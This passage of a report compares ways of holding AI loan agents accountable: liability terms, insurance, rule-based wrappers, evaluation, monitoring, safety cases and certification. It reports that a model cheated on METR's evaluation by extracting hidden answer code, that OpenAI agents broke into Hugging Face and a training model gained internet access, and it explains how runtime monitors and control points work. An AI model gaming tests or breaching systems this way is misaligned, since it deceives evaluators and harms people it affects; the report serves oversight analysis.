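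### Contracts that move the cost to the customer

While Congress considers making developers pay, at least one large provider has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. A lender that accepts such terms may have to pay for a fault in a model it cannot inspect or repair.

Providers can reasonably reply that the lender chose to use the agent for loan decisions, gave it access to accounts and could have checked its refusals. That is a good reason to make the lender pay for a missing date-of-birth check, but a much weaker one when the provider changed the model without notice, because only the provider could have prevented that fault.

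These terms mainly affect which company bears the final cost. They don't bind the applicant, who never signed them, and they can't limit her claim under the European Union's directive, which forbids contracts from excluding or reducing liability to the injured person. Some providers promise to reimburse customers who get sued, but according to the Observer article, these promises usually have a cap and don't prevent the lawsuit.

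### Insurance as payment and as scrutiny

If the provider won't share the cost, the lender may turn to an insurer. Insurance makes an injured person more likely to be paid, and it gives the insurer, another outsider, a reason to examine the agent beforehand. The reinsurer Munich Re, which has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, assesses a system's quality before insuring it. An insurer of the lender's agent could ask for test results, a log of its actions, limits on what it may do without approval, and notice of model changes. According to the Observer article, insurers and buyers led to the spread of maintenance records in aviation.

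The lender's insurer shares the applicant's interest in the lender making fewer mistakes, but once there is a claim, it wants to pay as little as possible and may help the lender fight her in court. It also has no general duty to publish what it finds.

Insurance cover for AI has become less certain. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. The exclusions are optional, so a lender would have to check whether its own policy includes one. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so a claim for a lost deposit would more likely fall under professional liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for that kind of policy too. A lender with both an exclusion and a "solely responsible" clause would have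 to pay from its own funds.

Insurers have little loss data for setting prices. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 lenders for a year without a claim, and a claim would cost €10 million. By the rule for clean runs, the chance of a claim could still be as high as 1% per lender per year. The expected cost per policy could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to €100,000.

With 3,000 independent lenders and no claims, the upper figure would fall to €10,000. But lenders that use the same model are not independent. If the shared model accounts for even 1% of the variation in outcomes, the earlier formula for repeated runs gives an effective sample of about 97 independent lenders, and the upper figure rises to about €300,000. A single faulty update could also lead thousands of lenders to claim in the same week. By the time the insurer has several years of data, the lenders will probably be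 using different models.

### When the harm exceeds the defendant's assets

Damages can't fully deter harm or compensate victims if the defendant is unable to pay them. Suppose a company with €50 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 billion of harm. A precaution costing €2 million a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is €10 million a year, so society would be much better off with the precaution. But the company can lose only its €50 million, so its own expected loss is €500,000 a year, and it saves money by doing nothing. If the harm happens, its victims recover at most 5% of their losses.

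Strict liability makes a successful claim more likely, which matters a great deal for smaller harms that are hard to prove, but it doesn't change this calculation because the company has no more money to pay damages. It helps with a large harm when several companies are liable and one of them can pay. Under the European Union's directive, people harmed by a small company's app could claim full compensation from a wealthy model provider if the provider's component was defective.

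Compulsory insurance addresses the problem more directly. If the company had to buy €1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about €10 million a year, before the insurer's costs. An insurer that could verify the precaution would charge almost nothing for the risk once it was in place, so the company could save nearly €10 million by spending €2 million. But if the insurer couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones, it would have to charge them the same. Victims would still be paid, but the company would have no financial reason to take the precaution.

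The scarcity of data is therefore the most serious objection to compulsory insurance for AI. Insurers might refuse to offer cover, or charge so much for uncertainty that safe small companies have to close. Keith reported that the Washington panel discussed a proposal modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The law also caps their total liability, so victims of a large enough accident would depend on Congress for the rest.

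A pool needs less precise pricing than private insurance because operators pay most of their contributions after an accident. The pool also gives each operator a reason to watch the others' safety. But it works only if the surviving operators can afford to contribute, and a fault in a model they all use could hurt them all at once.

The EU has not made insurance compulsory for AI. Its directive allows member states to set up schemes to compensate victims when nobody else can pay, preferably without public money. The German parliament has passed a resolution asking its government to examine a privately financed fund. It also asked the government to consider compulsory insurance, but only for the EU representatives of manufacturers based outside the EU. The resolution isn't binding, according to A&O Shearman.

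## Comparison with other assurance methods

Damages and insurance pay for harm after it happens, and most of the other controls described so far also begin with something the agent has already done. The lender, the provider or a regulator can also seek assurance earlier or in other ways, through formal proof and rule-based wrappers, evaluation before release, explanation, runtime monitoring, safety cases, or certification of the company's management. These methods support different claims, and variation in the agent's outputs weakens some methods far more than others.

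### Formal proof and rule-based wrappers

A formal proof can show that a decision follows logically from stated rules and facts. Such proofs are hard to obtain for what happens inside a large language model, so a designer can have the model read the documents and leave the decision to conventional software. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) does this for insurance claims.

1. A language model translates the insurer's terms into logical rules, once for each policy document. An expert can read and correct the rules.
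2. For each claim, a smaller model picks out the people, objects and facts it mentions, for example that Alice is Bob's sister.
3. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, checks whether the rules and facts together prove that the policy covers the claim.

In a lender's version, one rule might approve anyone who has a guarantor, or who has no unpaid debts and earns at least three times her repayments. The general form of a rule is

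for all x₁, …, xₙ: (C₁ ∨ … ∨ Cₖ) → G

where each C is a group of conditions that must all hold, ∨ means "or", and G is the result, here approval. The prover assumes that the result is false and looks for a contradiction with the rules and facts. If it finds one, the result must be true, and the prover can list the rules and facts it needed. If it finds none, the system rejects the claim.

A regulator with the saved rules and facts can rerun the prover and get the same answer every time. A language model extracts the facts, so they can still vary between extraction runs. In the tests, accuracy did not vary over repeated runs at temperature 0. On travel insurance claims it was 72.94%, compared with 65.88% when the same model did the reasoning alone. On dental claims the model alone did better, at 91.5% against 88.64%. After Peer and Stabinger corrected the travel rules by hand, accuracy on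 travel claims rose to 87.17%.

Both researchers work for the company Otera, they made the corrections themselves, and their data is private, so outsiders can't check these figures. The prover also doesn't fully explain the steady results, because when the model's reasoning was switched off, its own decisions were just as steady on two of the three kinds of claim, though less accurate.

Even with the corrected rules, the system got about one travel claim in eight wrong, although its logic was valid each time. Since it treats a missing proof as a rejection, one overlooked fact can turn an approval into a refusal. If the model misses the line about a loan applicant's guarantor, for example, the prover correctly finds that approval doesn't follow from the facts it was given. Peer and Stabinger call the design immune to prompt injection (hidden instructions in the input), but they concede that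 an attacker could alter the facts, and one false income figure might be enough to change a loan decision.

A rule-based wrapper supports a narrower claim. It is ordinary software between the agent and its tools that checks each action against fixed rules. For example, a rule might block a refusal letter unless the date of birth in the credit file matches the one in the application. That rule holds whatever the model produces, as long as every letter passes through the wrapper. A regulator can test the wrapper like any other program, but it does not catch mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

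### Evaluation before release

An evaluation is evidence of how one version of a system behaved on a set of tests before release. When outputs vary, the tester needs many runs to say anything about rare failures, as the rule for clean runs showed. She also has to decide how to score runs with unexpected behavior, and that decision can matter more than the number of runs.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

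When METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure, which is its usual method, the estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

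A lender's AI agent could pass a test by finding the expected verdicts in the test files. A regulator who receives only a final score can't tell whether this happened, so she also needs the transcripts and the scoring rules.

METR's arrangement with OpenAI also limits how far outsiders can rely on the result. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the report. It understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

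Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A lender has the same reason to turn each confirmed complaint into a test case for the next version of its agent.

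### Explanation and interpretability

An explanation supports a claim about why the system reached a result. It can come from the model's own written output or from interpretability research, which looks for the reasons in the model's internal computations. Both kinds are usually produced after the decision, though researchers can also examine a model during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire would do this inside OpenAI. Goodfire will publish its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and an applicant cannot repeat the work.

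Variation in a model's outputs makes its stated reasons less reliable, and affects its verdicts less. In Suzuki's 2026 tests, the passages a model cited often changed while its verdict stayed the same.

A stated reason is useful even if it isn't what caused the model's output. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that it refused her loan because her debts exceed 40% of her income. She can check the debts, the income and whether the lending policy contains that limit. If all three are right, the lender has justified the refusal, whatever happened inside the model. If any of them is wrong, she has a ground for appeal.

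Such a check can't detect an agent that applies the 40% limit to women but not to men, because every refusal letter to a woman would be accurate. Only a comparison across many applicants, or a test that changes an applicant's stated sex, would show the difference.

An accurate agent that gives no reasons could lead to more errors overall than a slightly less accurate one whose reasons people can check. A lender needs clerks who can tell when to overrule the agent, and a clerk who sees only a verdict has little to go on. People who value accuracy above explanation argue that the lender should use whichever system makes the fewest mistakes, but this overlooks the mistakes that clerks could catch if they saw the agent's reasons.

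### Monitoring while the agent runs

A monitor provides evidence of whether certain kinds of bad behaviour occurred while the system was running. Varying outputs are less of a problem for monitoring than for evaluation, because the monitor examines the run that affects the applicant.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company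 estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. These figures don't measure what share of harmful actions the monitor catches.

When harm is rare, a monitor's false alarms can far outnumber its real alerts. Suppose the lender's agent attempts a harmful action in 100 of 100,000 applications a year, and a monitor flags 90% of those applications and 1% of the rest. Staff get 90 real alerts and 999 false ones, so about one alert in 12 is real. A lender can manage to read 1,089 alerts a year, but with a false-alarm rate of 10% there would be more than 10,000, and staff might start dismissing them unread.

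An outsider can't judge a monitor by its number of alerts, since few alerts may mean either a safe agent or a weak monitor. A regulator could submit test applications with known faults, count how many trigger an alert and check the lender's log to see how staff responded.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. In a safety case for the lender's agent, the claim might be that wrongful refusals will stay below 1%, supported by an evaluation, proof that the tested model is the one in use, and figures on how many errors reviewers catch. Because outputs vary, most of the supporting claims have to be about rates, and one weak step can make the whole argument fail.

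*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on someone else's model, so the lender would need a safety case of its own.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

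*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team argues that its alignment methods, containment and monitoring are adequate. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem undermines it, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, the company must publish its findings.

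The proposal borrows from the audit trails described earlier. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions write-once storage for transcripts of agents' activity. It also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, so they would not have applied to the loan decision.

No published measurement yet shows whether these safety cases make training safer, and an incident from the same month illustrates how they can fail. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration fault, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Any safety case that assumed the training system was cut off from the internet would have been wrong that day, however strong its other parts were. In *Managing frontier AI risk*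 (2026), published in November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Outsiders can check safety cases only as far as the developer lets them. In November, OpenAI announced work by Goodfire and three other assessors that is meant to complement its safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. It may not request removals on the grounds that a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to attest. These terms give Apollo more freedom than OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, though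 thezvi argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Certification to a management standard

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to manage its AI systems by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, auditing itself and correcting the problems it finds. An outside certification body inspects the organisation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a management process and follows it. It doesn't show that the agent was right to refuse a particular applicant, or even that its error rate is low.

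Varying outputs hardly weaken a certificate, because outputs are not what it certifies. The public can see who holds a certificate and what it covers, but usually not the inspection report. The company chooses the coverage, so a lender could certify its customer-service chatbot and advertise the certificate while leaving its loan agent uncertified.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, which is a weaker claim than saying it is certified. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined whether certified organisations' AI systems make fewer harmful errors than those of other organisations. Until one does, a regulator can treat a certificate as evidence that someone is responsible for the agent and that a complaint will reach them, but not as evidence about the agent itself.

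### Five failures compared

Suppose five things go wrong at the lender. Its policy ignores income earned abroad, so the agent refuses a woman who could easily repay, even though it follows every rule. The provider replaces the agreed model with a cheaper one. Once in thousands of applications, the agent charges a fee to the wrong customer. The agent penalises career breaks, which more women than men have. It emails one applicant's credit file to a stranger, who reads it. The table compares what each method can do about these failures. "External controls" means the records, identity checks, audits and recourse covered in earlier sections.

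| Failure | External controls | Proof and rules | Evaluation | Explanation | Monitoring | Safety case | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but permitted decision | Correct it on appeal | Allow it | Finds it if testers know the right answer | Can reveal the bad rule | Rarely notices it | Covers it only if accuracy is part of the claim | May require an appeals process |
| Substituted model | Detect it, given a trusted copy or attestation | Still enforce their rules | Tested the wrong model | Little help | May notice changed behaviour | No longer applies | Little help |
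| Rare harmful action | Establish what happened | Block it if a rule covers it | Likely to miss it | Helps find the cause | May stop it | Forces an estimate of the risk | Requires follow-up |
| Biased pattern | Find it in the log | Can enforce bias in the rules | Finds it with enough applicants | Suggests which factor to test | Shows it only in totals | Covers it only if fairness is part of the claim | Requires someone to look |
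| Leak that nobody can recall | Identify the recipients and support a claim | Block known routes | Finds common routes | No help | May limit its size | Can require limits beforehand | Requires a response plan |

External controls appear in every row, but in three of the five they act only after the damage is done. Proof and rules are strongest where someone can state in advance what the agent must never do. They are weakest when the rules are faulty.

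### The argument for system structure

In a 2026 working paper posted on SSRN and Zenodo, Thomas Geßler argues that accountability should rest on how the whole system is built rather than on methods that focus on the model.

1. Regulators expect to be able to audit a high-risk system, trace its decisions and assign liability for them.
2. A language model's outputs vary, nobody can reproduce them, and investigators can attribute them only in part.
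3. Explanations, documentation and checks after the event therefore can't deliver what regulators expect. People end up assigning responsibility after the harm, when the system should have enforced it during the decision.
4. Verification, provenance and "non-decision", the ability to withhold a decision, should therefore be built into the process that produces each decision.

A companion paper, published under the spelling Gessler, develops the idea of non-decision. It argues that nobody can responsibly run a system that has to answer every input, because such a system gives plausible answers even when it is uncertain. An explanation of how the system produced an answer can't settle whether the system should have released it.

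*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) makes a similar proposal more concrete. In high-stakes fields, a system could assert or deny something only if it supplied a certificate that the public could inspect and contest. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined". The lender's agent could then refuse the applicant only with evidence attached, and every other doubtful case would go to a person.

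The second step of Geßler's argument is too strong. Thinking Machines made a language model's outputs repeatable by replacing the kernels, so outputs are hard to reproduce largely because of how companies run their services. The step is close to the truth, though, for a closed model on someone else's server. A lender can add a non-decision state with a few lines of ordinary code around the model, although the companion paper treats the lack of one as a basic limit that better data or more computing can't remove. Deciding when to use that state is harder, since an agent that abstains too often leaves most of the work to people.

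The conclusion is also untested, because Geßler deliberately offers principles without technical specifications, which leaves no system to measure. ATA is perhaps the closest to a trial, because software outside the model makes the decision, shows the grounds for it and can refer a case to a person. Its results support the view that structure can make decisions consistent and checkable, but its errors show that a decision can be wrong even when its certificate is valid.

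Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, written for the British trade body techUK, argues that people can assign accountability in high-stakes AI only if designers have provided clear decision rights, auditable evidence and control points. But the customer who won his case against Air Canada had none of these and relied on a screenshot. Good design makes it easier to hold a company to account and may be indispensable in complicated cases, but it isn't legally necessary when the facts are simple.

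### Harm that comes before the record

One objection to relying on structure is that even a perfect record of how a credit file leaked can't undo the leak. An AIhub article describes an "accountability vacuum", in which a system's power to act outgrows people's ability to assign responsibility and repair harm. The article attributes this partly to AI systems acting faster than anyone can intervene.

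Structure includes limits that work before the action as well as records that help afterwards. The lender can deny the agent access to outside email addresses, hold messages in a queue, or require approval for any irreversible action. A quick way to stop the agent also helps, but it can't replace these limits. IT之家 reported that, according to OpenAI, a central control can halt further model output in its research systems within 35 seconds of the order. In 35 seconds, an agent that sends ten credit files a second would send 350, on top of those it sent before someone noticed the problem and gave the order.

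This answers most of the objection, but some irreversible harm will get past every limit. The record can then only help the lender warn the people affected and help them claim damages, which may exceed what the company can pay.

### Disclosure without sanctions

Critics can also fairly object that disclosure changes little if a company faces no consequences when its records look bad. For example, a recent OpenAI proposal calls for capability thresholds but leaves open who would enforce them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed threshold. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but outsiders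 can't verify them because they come from internal code.

Accountability, in Bovens's definition, requires that the actor may face consequences, and a log cannot impose any. Software can only block an action, although Geßler writes of technically enforcing responsibility. Only a court or a regulator can make the lender pay for a wrongful refusal.

Sanctions also depend on evidence, but lawmakers can penalize its absence. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, so a company can't escape by refusing to open its records. Public authorities can also turn incidents into lawsuits. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but unlike a voluntary report,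 a court can order a company to change its conduct. The objection therefore applies to voluntary disclosure, but much less to records that a court can demand.

### Paperwork in place of judgment

A lender can also fill in every field of its records without anyone thinking about the applicant. A clerk who approves 200 refusals an hour spends 18 seconds on each on average, but the log will still contain 200 human reviews, each with a valid signature and time.

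More fields in the log would not solve this, but an auditor can test the clerk's judgment directly by mixing 50 refusals with known errors into her normal work. The review is effective if she catches 45, but if she catches only five, the lender should not be allowed to count it as a safeguard. OpenAI's safety-case proposal addresses the same problem with a dissenting report, in which someone must argue against the documents. The report's author would still be an OpenAI employee, so an outside critic with the same access would be more convincing.

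Testing reviewers doesn't fully answer the objection, because they may apply a bad rule perfectly. Geßler wants systems to establish whether an output was permitted, but someone has to decide what to permit. Du and Chen found that the verdict on culpability often changes with the standard of duty. A structure that enforces the lender's policy will also enforce its neglect of foreign income, and only people with the authority to change the policy can correct that.

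None of the three objections refutes Geßler's more cautious claim that methods centred on the model are not enough alone. Whether structure should come before those methods depends on the failure. Structure should come first for a leak, because access limits work even if nobody understands the model, but not for a biased pattern, which a lender can find only by studying how the agent treats different people.

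### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

For the applicant with foreign income, an appeal, readable rules and a searchable log are useful in combination. The lender learns of the mistake through the appeal and can correct the faulty rule because the rules are written down separately from the model. In Peer and Stabinger's experiment, each kind of correction to the rules added almost five percentage points to accuracy. The lender can then search the log for everyone else it refused on the same ground, including those who never complained.

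An evaluation needs an identity check to stay valid after release, because the provider may not always run the model that was tested. Suppose testers found that the agreed model makes serious errors in 0.1% of cases, but the provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model that makes them in 3%. The true rate is 0.39% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3%), almost four times the published figure. Token-DiFR, activation fingerprints or attestation could reveal the substitution, but to find out how harmful it was, the lender would have to evaluate the cheaper model too.

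Rules and monitoring work well together against rare harmful actions if they miss different things. Suppose fixed rules block 80 of the 100 harmful attempts in the earlier example. A monitor that catches 90% of the remaining 20 leaves two, but one that looks for the same things as the rules may miss all 20. A safety case is a good place to state how independent the two layers are, because a critic can then challenge that assumption. The monitor's alert must also come before the action takes effect, so an alert that takes half an hour is useful only if the fee or letter is held for at least that long. The audit trail is needed for the attempts that both layers miss.

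Before release, the lender can check for bias with the paired tests described earlier. An auditor can then compare real decisions in the log to find the penalty for career breaks. Interpretability methods or a study of the stated reasons can suggest which factor to examine, and rerunning cases with that factor changed can confirm its effect. After correcting the agent, the lender should repeat the tests on new applicants, because tests on the old applicants no longer show how well the correction works in general.

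For the leak, the order of the methods matters most. Access limits come first because they reduce what the agent can send and to whom. Delaying the message gives the monitor time to raise an alert, and if the message has already gone, the lender can use the log to identify whom to warn. With only the log, the lender can tell the applicant accurately who has her credit file, but it can't undo the disclosure.
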